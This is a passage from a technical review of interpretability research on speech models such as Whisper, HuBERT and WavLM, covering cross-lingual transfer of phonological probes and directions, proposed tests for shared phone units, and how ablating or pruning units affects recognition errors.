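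Transfer scores also need to be compared with how well each classifier works in its own language. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) tested probes in 17 languages and found that transfer fell as the grammatical distance between languages grew, with a correlation of −0.66. Four of the probes were no better than chance in their own language, so they had nothing to transfer. Without these four, the correlation weakened to −0.47. Whisper's last layer might likewise show better transfer only because phonemes are easier to detect there in every language.

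Choi and colleagues transferred phonological vectors, rather than classifiers, between languages. They computed the vectors from some of the VoxAngeles languages, added them to WavLM's output for phones in the remaining languages, and rebuilt the speech with a vocoder trained on 102 languages. The acoustic measurements changed in nearly the same way as they had for English. This is good evidence that vectors from one group of languages work on another group. Because the languages in each group were pooled, it doesn't show whether a vector from one language works on another.

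Some articulatory features seem to transfer between languages better than others. In *Multilingual Phonological Feature Recognition with Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier of these features on English, German, Spanish and Czech and tested it on three other languages. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of a feature's occurrences that the classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

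| Property | Training languages | French | Italian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voicing | 96.1–97.7 | 92.9 | 92.8 | 94.4 |
| Manner | 88.9–92.6 | 71.5 | 71.5 | 72.7 |
| Place | 89.9–92.3 | 73.4 | 67.6 | 67.7 |
| Vowel height and backness | 87.2–93.4 | 79.6 | 82.1 | 55.9 |

The high score for voicing is compatible with a direction shared across languages but does not require one. Voicing has an advantage because it has only two classes, while place has five and manner has nine. The multilingual encoder had also already learned from French and Russian, so only the classifier was new to them. The classifier is a small network with several layers, so it could learn different cues for different languages and combine them.

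### Directions computed separately for each language

The obvious test is to compute a voicing direction in each language and measure the cosine between them. Muller, Ortiz Barrañón and Roberts (2026), in *Training-Free Cross-Lingual Dysarthria Severity Assessment via Phonological Subspace Analysis*, came close to doing this. They wanted to measure dysarthria, a group of speech disorders caused by neurological damage. Using HuBERT BASE, they computed directions for nasality, voicing and other features from healthy speakers of English, Spanish, Dutch, Mandarin and French, with separate directions for each language. They then measured how well each direction separated a speaker's phones:

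$$d' = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average positions, along the direction, of phones with and without the feature, and $\sigma$ is the spread within the two groups. Healthy speakers averaged 4.31 for nasality in English, 2.84 in Spanish and 5.64 in Mandarin, so an encoder trained on English separates nasals from other stops in all three languages.

The sizes of these numbers can't be compared across languages because they depend too much on the recordings. Even with equal numbers of phones per speaker, healthy English speakers averaged 4.76 in one collection and 1.91 in another. Muller and colleagues do not report cosines between the directions themselves.

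*Phonological Subspace Collapse Is Aetiology-Specific and Cross-Lingually Stable* (2026), a larger study by the same three researchers, does report a similarity between languages, with an average cosine of 0.958 for healthy speakers of 12 languages. However, each vector compared is a list of five $d'$ values, one per consonant feature. The cosine therefore shows whether languages separate the features to similar relative degrees. Two languages could have identical lists even if each feature's direction in one language were perpendicular to its direction in the other.

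Cosine similarity can also easily be high when all the numbers are positive. In the earlier study, the averages for nasality, stridency and sonorance were 4.31, 2.95 and 3.65 in English and 2.84, 3.09 and 2.00 in Spanish. The cosine between the two lists is 0.97, even though the highest value is for nasality in English and stridency in Spanish.

Comparing the actual directions would take little extra work. The comparison should use only phones found in both languages, since a language without [z] has a different average for voiced consonants even if the encoder represents each shared phone the same way in both languages. It would also need the cosine between directions computed from two groups of speakers of the same language, to show how much of any difference comes from speakers and microphones.

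### Changing the language inside a recogniser

Yanuka and colleagues show that a multilingual recogniser's treatment of phones depends partly on which language it takes the speech to be. They averaged the internal vectors of POWSM and PhoneticXeus for each of 16 languages. The differences between 16 averages span 15 directions, which form what they call the language subspace. They then took recordings in one language and, in several successive blocks, replaced each frame's position in this subspace with the average position of another language $B$:

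$$h \leftarrow h - \mathrm{proj}(h) + \mathrm{proj}(c_B)$$

Here $h$ is the frame's vector, $c_B$ is the average vector for language $B$, and proj keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the subspace.

The recognisers lost 86–88% of their recall for phonemes that language $B$ lacks, and often output phonemes of $B$ instead. Recall of shared phonemes fell only a quarter to a third as much. Equally large changes in a random subspace had little effect. The team found a similar subspace in Whisper, and editing it changed the language of the transcript.

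The survival of shared phonemes is consistent with an encoder that uses the same units for [t] in English and French, and with one that uses separate units. In the second case, the edit might switch off the units for English [t] and switch on those for French [t], and the recogniser would still write the same symbol. Only tracking the units would distinguish these possibilities.

### Studies of single neurons

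As of December 2026, no one appears to have compared phone units across languages in Whisper or in the multilingual encoders XLS-R (trained on 128 languages) and MMS (trained on more than 1,100). The studies that assigned phone labels to units in HuBERT, MelHuBERT and Whisper all used English recordings.

The closest neuron study is about languages rather than phones. In *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control in Multilingual Speech-Text Models*, Nakai, Suresh and Demberg (2026) searched the decoders of two models, both of which accept speech and text, for neurons that respond to a particular language. In SeamlessM4T, only 5–7% of the neurons selected with one kind of input were also selected with the other. In Qwen2-Audio, the overlap was 45–47%. Randomly chosen sets overlapped by 14–16%, so the selected neurons in SeamlessM4T overlapped less than expected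 by chance. Nakai and colleagues note that neuron-level studies of multilingual speech-text models are scarce.

*Sharing Matters* (2024) runs translations of the same input through a language model and sorts the neurons by whether they are active for every language, some languages or only one. The paper deals only with text, but one could sort phone units the same way, using recordings of the same phone from different languages in place of translations.

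### A test for shared phone units

The test has two parts, matching and removal. For matching, a researcher would run English and Spanish recordings through one multilingual encoder, ideally using bilingual speakers so that the voices are the same. For each phone, they would rank the units separately for each language by how much more often each unit is active on that phone than on others. They would then count how many of the top 50 units appear in both lists.

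In a block of 3,072 neurons, two random lists of 50 would share 0.8 neurons on average. That overlap is too easy to exceed, so an untrained copy of the encoder would provide a better lower baseline. Two groups of English speakers would provide an upper baseline, since even their lists won't match perfectly.

For removal, the researcher would select units using English alone, ablate them, and measure recognition in both languages. If $\Delta E$ is the rise in the error rate for a phone, the ratio

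$$R = \frac{\Delta E_{\text{Spanish}}}{\Delta E_{\text{English}}}$$

would be near 1 if the languages depend equally on the units and near 0 if Spanish does not need them. Nakai and colleagues used a similar ratio to compare effects on speech and text. Removing equally many units from the middle of the ranking would show how much damage comes from deleting any units at all. The experiment should also run in the other direction, with units selected in Spanish.

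Stops would be a useful first test, because English and Spanish use the same phoneme symbols for different stop sounds. The table gives rough voice onset times for stops at the start of a word. French is similar to Spanish.

| Stop | Voice onset time |
|---|---|
| Spanish /b/ | −100 ms |
| Spanish /p/ | 5 ms |
| English /b/ | 5 ms |
| English /p/ | 60 ms |

Spanish /p/ and English /b/ are thus nearly the same phone. A unit that responds to this phone could serve both languages equally, but forced alignment would label it as a [b] unit in English and a [p] unit in Spanish. Matching units by these labels would miss the shared unit. The next table shows how four hypothetical units would behave and what removing them would do, assuming the encoder has no spare copies of them.

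| Unit responds to | Active in English | Active in Spanish | Errors in English | Errors in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voicing before the release | rarely | /b/ | few | /b/ becomes /p/ |
| Voicing just after the release | /b/ | /p/ | /b/ becomes /p/ | /p/ becomes /b/ |
| A long delay with a puff of breath | /p/ | rarely | /p/ becomes /b/ | few |
| The phoneme /b/, however pronounced | /b/ | /b/ | /b/ becomes /p/ | /b/ becomes /p/ |

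The researcher should therefore measure voice onset time in each recording and plot the unit's activation against it, separately for each language. A unit that responds to the sound itself would have the same curve in both languages. A unit for the phoneme /b/ would switch off at roughly 25 milliseconds in English but close to zero in Spanish.

The same recordings would show whether English and Spanish share a voicing direction. If the encoder has one direction for voice onset time, the step from /p/ to /b/ should point the same way in both languages, with a cosine near 1. If it has separate directions for voicing and aspiration, as PanPhon has separate features, the English step would mostly remove aspiration and the Spanish step would add voicing, so the cosine could be close to 0. Choi and colleagues produced a Spanish-like [b] with the English voicing vector, which favours a single direction,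 although the vocoder may have contributed to the result.

Yanuka and colleagues found that recognisers estimate the language from the whole recording, so a unit might respond differently to English /b/ and Spanish /p/ because of the surrounding words. One could test this by inserting the same recorded syllable into an English sentence and a Spanish one. If the unit's activation changes, the context must be the cause. Moving the encoder's language coordinates from English to Spanish, with the audio unchanged, would then show whether the estimated language causes the change or only the neighbouring sounds do.

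## Removing units and measuring the errors

Researchers can test whether a recogniser depends on a unit by ablating it (fixing its activation at zero or at its average) and counting the new errors. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published phone or word error rates from such a test on phone or articulatory units in Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT. The effect of removing these units on recognition is therefore only partly known. The closest evidence comes from a classifier of spoken letters, pruning experiments, and a single altered Whisper transcript.

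### Zero or the average

A neuron with activation $a_i$ adds $a_i v_i$ to the output of its feedforward network. Fixing the activation at a value $m$ changes that output to

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) + (m - a_i)\,v_i$$

Zero ablation sets $m = 0$. Average ablation sets $m$ to the neuron's mean activation over many frames, which keeps the input to later blocks closer to its usual range.

For a unit that responds to a single phone, the choice hardly matters. If an [m] unit has an activation of 4 on 2% of frames and 0 elsewhere, its average is 0.08. The choice matters more for a voicing unit, because most frames of speech are voiced. Of the two hypothetical networks for [t], [d], [p] and [b], one has a neuron for each phone and the other has neurons for stops, voiced stops and labial stops. Suppose that active neurons have an activation of 1, that the recogniser picks the phone whose usual activation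 vector is nearest, and that the voicing neuron also responds to other voiced sounds and is active on 70% of all frames.

| Change | [t] becomes | [d] becomes | [p] becomes | [b] becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [b] neuron at 0 | [t] | [d] | [p] | [t] |
| Voicing neuron at 0 | [t] | [t] | [p] | [p] |
| Voicing neuron at its average, 0.7 | [d] | [d] | [b] | [b] |

Setting the voicing neuron to zero makes voiced stops voiceless, while setting it to its average value makes voiceless stops voiced. A researcher therefore has to choose the replacement value before predicting the errors. Removing the [b] neuron leaves a vector of zeros, which is nearest to [t], so removing a phone's unit does not necessarily turn that phone into its closest neighbour.

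### The errors to expect from a voicing unit

If a unit really encodes voicing, setting it to zero should make the recogniser output [p] for [b], [t] for [d] and [s] for [z], and leave [p], [t] and [s] unchanged. Vowels, [m] and [n] lose their voicing too, but the recogniser should still identify them because English has no voiceless versions to confuse them with. The prediction is more certain for [z] than for [b] at the start of a word, where English speakers often delay voicing.

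An overall error rate could easily hide this pattern. *Multi-Task Learning for Non-Canonical Phoneme Recognition via Articulatory Feature Decomposition* (2026) describes a recogniser with a separate component, or head, for each of several articulatory features. Its phoneme error rate was 14.13% with all the heads, and removing any one head raised that rate by only 0.08 to 0.44 percentage points. But removing the roundedness head increased roundedness errors by 5.7%. It also increased insertions by 2.9% and deletions by 2.5%, so the head affected more than the feature it was built for.

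Listing the errors phone by phone is not enough to show what a unit does, because general damage to the recogniser also turns some [b]s into [p]s. In *When Less Is More?* (2026), researchers removed the top layers of a speech recogniser and examined its errors on Sardinian. Most substitutions were between phonemes that differ in a single articulatory feature, such as voicing, manner or vowel height. But the vowels /i/, /u/ and /a/ were also among the phonemes that the recogniser most often dropped or replaced. If removing a suspected voicing unit leaves the vowels intact, that may therefore be better evidence of its role than [b]s and [d]s turning into [p]s and [t]s.

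One way to put a number on the pattern is the share of added errors that change voicing and nothing else:

$$V = \frac{\Delta E_{\text{voicing only}}}{\Delta E_{\text{all}}}$$

If removing a suspected voicing unit gives a $V$ of 0.8 and removing other units gives 0.3, the unit has a specific effect. If both give 0.3, the recogniser may need the unit for everything.

### Random units and the dictionary's own errors

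For a fair comparison, the control units should be chosen at random from those whose removal changes the vectors by about the same amount on the same recordings. Many units in a dictionary trained partly on music are inactive during speech, so removing them would not affect recognition.

Yanuka and colleagues used a control of this kind when they changed the language inside their two phone recognisers and a speech synthesiser. This edit lowered recall of phonemes missing from the target language by 0.35 to 0.78, while an equally large shift in a random subspace lowered it by only 0.03 to 0.06. They also set the language coordinates to the average of all 16 languages, which erases the information without pointing to a particular language. In the recognisers, this caused only about half as much loss as moving the coordinates to another language. Replacing a property with a wrong value can therefore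 do much more damage than erasing it.

To change a dictionary unit, researchers usually encode the activation vector, alter the unit, and pass the reconstruction $\hat x$ to the rest of the model. The reconstruction is imperfect even if they alter nothing. When Aparin and colleagues inserted their dictionary into the last layer of Whisper small's encoder, the word error rate on clean LibriSpeech rose from 5.1% to 5.2%. The damage from removing a unit should therefore be measured against the 5.2% rate.

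The effect can be larger on other audio. On noisy recordings without intelligible speech, inserting the dictionary cut the share that Whisper classified as speech from 51% to 36%, and Aparin and colleagues say that this needs further study. A researcher can avoid the problem by subtracting only the unit's own contribution from the original vector:

$$x \leftarrow x - z_j\,w_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the unit's activation and $w_j$ its direction. Everything that the dictionary fails to reconstruct then stays in place.

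Aparin and colleagues also measured the effect of changing many units at once, but their aim was to stop Whisper from transcribing noise as speech. They chose the 100 units that best predicted this mistake and pushed each one the opposite way. A push of 1 raised the word error rate on real speech to 5.5%, and a push of 3 raised it to 98.4%. A change that large ruins the transcript, so the errors would be little help in working out what the 100 units represent.

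### How knowledge of words hides the damage

Whisper's decoder chooses words by combining the encoder's output with the words that are likely in the context. For *bat* and *pat*, the trade-off resembles Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\textit{bat} \mid \text{audio})}{P(\textit{pat} \mid \text{audio})} = \frac{P(\text{audio} \mid \textit{bat})}{P(\text{audio} \mid \textit{pat})} \times \frac{P(\textit{bat})}{P(\textit{pat})}$$

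Suppose someone says *the bat sat down*, and the intact encoder favours *bat* over *pat* by 100 to 1. After the ablation, the encoder favours *pat* by 5 to 1. If the context makes *bat* 50 times as likely as *pat*, the combined odds are still 10 to 1 for *bat*, and the transcript is correct. In *say bat again*, where either word could occur, the same damage produces an error.

Removing units can greatly increase the word error rate. If [m] makes up 2% of phones and words have three phones on average, about 6% of words contain an [m]. Losing every [m] could raise the word error rate by 6 percentage points. If the decoder repaired 95% of these words from context, the rise would be 0.3 points, only three times the effect of inserting the dictionary.

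In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) showed that context can override sound even in a recogniser with no units removed. They generated 700 sentences in which a similar-sounding word would fit better than the spoken one, such as *white lice* where a listener would expect *white rice*. Whisper large-v3 wrote the expected word in 153 of them.

They then intervened on those 153 sentences by patching. They recorded the model's activations on white noise and put them in place of a component's activations on the sentence, or mixed the two:

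$$\tilde a = (1 - \alpha)\,a_{\text{sentence}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{noise}}$$

A component here is a whole part of a layer, such as its attention or its feedforward network. Patching encoder components restored the spoken word in 130 of the 153 sentences, and patching decoder components restored it in 126. At least one of the two worked in 136 sentences. Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder itself carries expectations about words, and that these can override the sound.

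That conclusion is plausible, but the patching is weaker evidence for it than it appears. The three counts imply that 120 sentences could be corrected from either side. In many of them, the two words may have had nearly equal scores, so almost any disturbance could have changed which one was transcribed. The team tried many components and seems to have counted a sentence as restored if any one patch worked. A useful comparison would be how often the same patches turn a correctly transcribed *rice* into *lice*.

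*Do speech foundation models really learn words?* reports word information in HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, which is further evidence that encoders carry knowledge of words. If someone removes a voicing unit in an early block, later blocks might therefore recover the [b] of *bat* from the rest of the sentence. Replacing Whisper's decoder with a simple phone classifier would not prevent this. However, comparing the errors just after the ablated block with those at the end of the encoder would show how much the later blocks repair.

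Heavy damage creates the opposite problem by causing errors that can't be traced to particular phones. Glazer and colleagues also saw such errors when they passed the output of earlier encoder layers directly to Whisper's decoder, skipping the layers above. Up to about layer 22 of 32, the transcript was usually empty or a stray punctuation mark. Between layers 20 and 27, the decoder sometimes produced a fluent sentence that began like the recording but ended differently. One speaker's "Yes, I need repose" became "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". Around layer 30, about 60% of the transcripts became repetitive.

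Nonsense syllables and pairs of equally likely words would keep context from affecting the results. It also helps to use only items that the intact model gets right. In their work on word repetition, Momeni and colleagues first checked that the network could repeat both the original sequence and the one with a phoneme replaced, so a failure after the edit was due to the edit.

### Erasing the letter A

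Aparin and colleagues come closest to removing a speech sound from an encoder. They used the same five speakers' recordings of letter names and the same ranking of HuBERT's dictionary units for each vowel. They deleted the units, starting with the highest-ranked, and retrained a classifier on the remaining units after each deletion.

Erasing *A* took 1,152 deletions, or 19% of the units. The classifier continued to recognise the other vowels well, with a Matthews correlation above 0.75 (1 is perfect and 0 is guessing), until more than 27% of the units, or about 1,660, were gone. For about 500 deletions, then, the classifier had lost *A* but still recognised the other vowels, which is good evidence that the units are partly selective.

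The English name of *A* is a diphthong that glides towards the vowel of *see*, the name of *I* is also a diphthong, and the name of *U* begins with a consonant. The 1,152 units may therefore include some for the glide, its timing, or the way these five people say the letter.

The number of units that must be deleted to erase a vowel also depends heavily on the classifier. The main test used logistic regression without a penalty on large weights. With the standard penalty, deleting 160 to 400 units was enough. Aparin and colleagues prefer the larger count from the unpenalised test, because a penalised classifier may fail to use information that is still there. But they acknowledge that the unpenalised classifier was trained on more units than recordings and was numerically unstable. The true number is uncertain, though both estimates are far larger than the one or two units needed to recognise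 a vowel.

The test also didn't involve transcription, since HuBERT has no decoder and the classifier only had to choose between letters. The team retrained the classifier after every deletion, so it could switch to whatever information was left, which a finished recogniser can't do. Suppose that two neurons both signal voicing and the recogniser's output layer uses only one of them. If that neuron is deleted, the recogniser can no longer tell [b] from [p], but a retrained classifier can use the other neuron. A recogniser might therefore miss the vowel after many fewer than 1,152 deletions.

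### Why a sound is easier to read than to erase

A classifier can recognise a sound from one or two units, but erasing the sound means removing several hundred, because the information is redundant. Even units that carry it only weakly have to be removed.

Weak sources add up. Let $d'$ again be the distance between a unit's average activations with and without the sound, divided by the spread. For two equally common classes, a classifier that uses this unit has an accuracy of $\Phi(d'/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. If $n$ units have the same $d'$ and vary independently, the best combination of them has

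$$d'_{\text{combined}} = \sqrt{n}\;d'$$

Imagine a dictionary with one strong unit for a vowel, with a $d'$ of 3, and 1,000 weak ones with a $d'$ of 0.1.

| Units available | Combined $d'$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The strong unit alone | 3.0 | 93% |
| One weak unit | 0.1 | 52% |
| 10 weak units | 0.32 | 56% |
| 100 weak units | 1.0 | 69% |
| All 1,000 weak units | 3.2 | 94% |

The strong unit is enough to recognise the vowel, but deleting it changes almost nothing because the weak units together recognise the vowel equally well. Accuracy falls below 60% only when about 25 weak units are left. None of the weak units would look like a vowel unit on its own. Real units are not independent, so their evidence adds up more slowly than in this example, and a classifier needs many recordings to find the right weights for them. A penalty on large weights makes weak units harder to use, which probably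 explains why the penalised classifier stopped recognising the vowels so much sooner.

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, measured this redundancy for directions rather than units. They split each vector from HuBERT's eleventh layer into two parts,

$$x = Px + (I - P)x$$

where $P$ keeps a small set of directions, one for each of 39 phone classes, and $I - P$ keeps everything else. They then trained one phone classifier on each part. Its accuracy on $Px$ is the retention, and its accuracy on the remainder is the leakage. If a set of directions contains all the information about phones, retention is high and leakage is no better than guessing.

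They compared several ways of choosing the directions. The directions that an ordinary phone classifier uses had nearly perfect retention but very high leakage, so a new classifier could still recognise phones after those directions were removed. Even random directions retained a good deal of phone information. LEACE was the best method overall. It chooses directions so that, once they are removed, no linear classifier can do better than guessing on the data used to find them, but substantial leakage remained on new recordings with different speakers.

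Naowarat and colleagues point out that several different sets of directions can each appear to be the one set of phone directions. The same caution applies to units. Aparin and colleagues ranked units by how well they separate vowels, but a recogniser does not necessarily use the units at the top of that list.

Redundancy also limits what removing single units can reveal. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) removed units one at a time from a small network that takes a word as phonemes and repeats it. After most removals, the network's error rate was still below 20%. Removals in the encoder did more harm than removals in the decoder. Whisper small has 36,864 encoder neurons, so removing one will probably have even less effect. A useful experiment would therefore remove groups of increasing size.

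### Keeping the phone neurons and pruning the rest

In their pruning test, Lin and colleagues kept MelHuBERT's property neurons for phones, gender and pitch and deleted the rest, about 80% of all neurons. They then continued MelHuBERT's self-supervised training on 960 hours of speech until the model stopped improving.

For comparison, they pruned equally many neurons by the size of their weights, removing those with the smallest value of

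$$\lVert k_i \rVert_1 + \lVert v_i \rVert_1$$

where $k_i$ is the pattern that neuron $i$ checks for and $v_i$ is the vector it adds. Lin and colleagues report that protecting the property neurons significantly reduced the loss in phone recognition, speaker identification and the reconstruction of pitch. They show the phone error rates only in a chart, without stating the values.

In a second experiment, on phone neurons alone, the team fine-tuned MelHuBERT to recognise phones, then alternately pruned and retrained it until about 5% of its neurons were left, or some 150 per block. Protecting the phone neurons again gave better results than pruning by weight size.

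This is fairly good evidence that the selection method finds useful neurons. It is weaker evidence that recognition depends on them, because the surviving neurons can learn new functions during retraining. The follow-up study has the same problem, since Lin and colleagues pruned 128 neurons at a time and trained for another 25,000 steps after each round. Weight size is also a crude baseline, because a neuron with small weights can still be important. Protecting an equal number of random or highly active neurons would show whether responding to phones is what matters.

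The team deleted only the gender property neurons without retraining. They fine-tuned a model to identify speakers, then replaced the output vectors $v_i$ of the "male" or "female" neurons with zeros, which has the same effect as zero ablation. The table shows how much the error rate rose, in percentage points.

| Neurons erased | Male speakers | Female speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 22.43 | 2.24 |
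| Female | 4.10 | 18.58 |

Each set of neurons matters much more for its own group. General damage can't explain both rows, because it would harm the same group more in each case. The comparison is therefore valid even without random neurons as a control.

The same design would work for phones. Lin and colleagues have lists of neurons for vowels, voiced consonants and unvoiced consonants, as well as a MelHuBERT fine-tuned for phone recognition. Zeroing the vowel neurons should raise the error rate much more for vowels than for consonants, and zeroing either set of consonant neurons should raise it much more for consonants. The lists could not be used to test voicing, because the selection method discards neurons that detect voicing.

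### Turning "th" around in Whisper

Only Sadov has shown that changing a speech-sound unit can alter a Whisper transcript. The unit is number 30 in the 200-entry dictionary for Whisper tiny, and its top examples contain "th". When Sadov loaded one LibriSpeech recording into the viewer and set the unit's "ablation factor" to −1, the "th" disappeared from several parts of the transcript.

A factor of −1 does more than remove the unit. If the factor multiplies the activation, as Sadov's other examples suggest, the unit's contribution changes from $z_j w_j$ to $-z_j w_j$. The vector moves twice as far as it would with the unit at zero, and in a direction that may never occur in real speech. In Yanuka and colleagues' experiments, erasing the language information did about half as much damage as replacing it, so the model might well still recognize "th" with a factor of 0.

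It is also unclear from the description what replaced the "th". A transcript with *dis* for *this* would suggest that the unit carries information about the consonant, but if the word *the* is missing, the decoder could simply have skipped a short, unstressed word. Some words might also change even with a factor of 1 if the viewer passes on the dictionary's reconstruction, because 200 entries cannot rebuild a 384-number vector exactly.

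One could settle these points with Sadov's published code by transcribing a whole test set with the factor at 1, 0 and −1, repeating this for other equally active units, and counting the errors on every phone, including the [θ] of *thin* and the [ð] of *this*. If the unit represents these two phones as a class, errors should increase on both but change little on [s], [z], [t] and [d].
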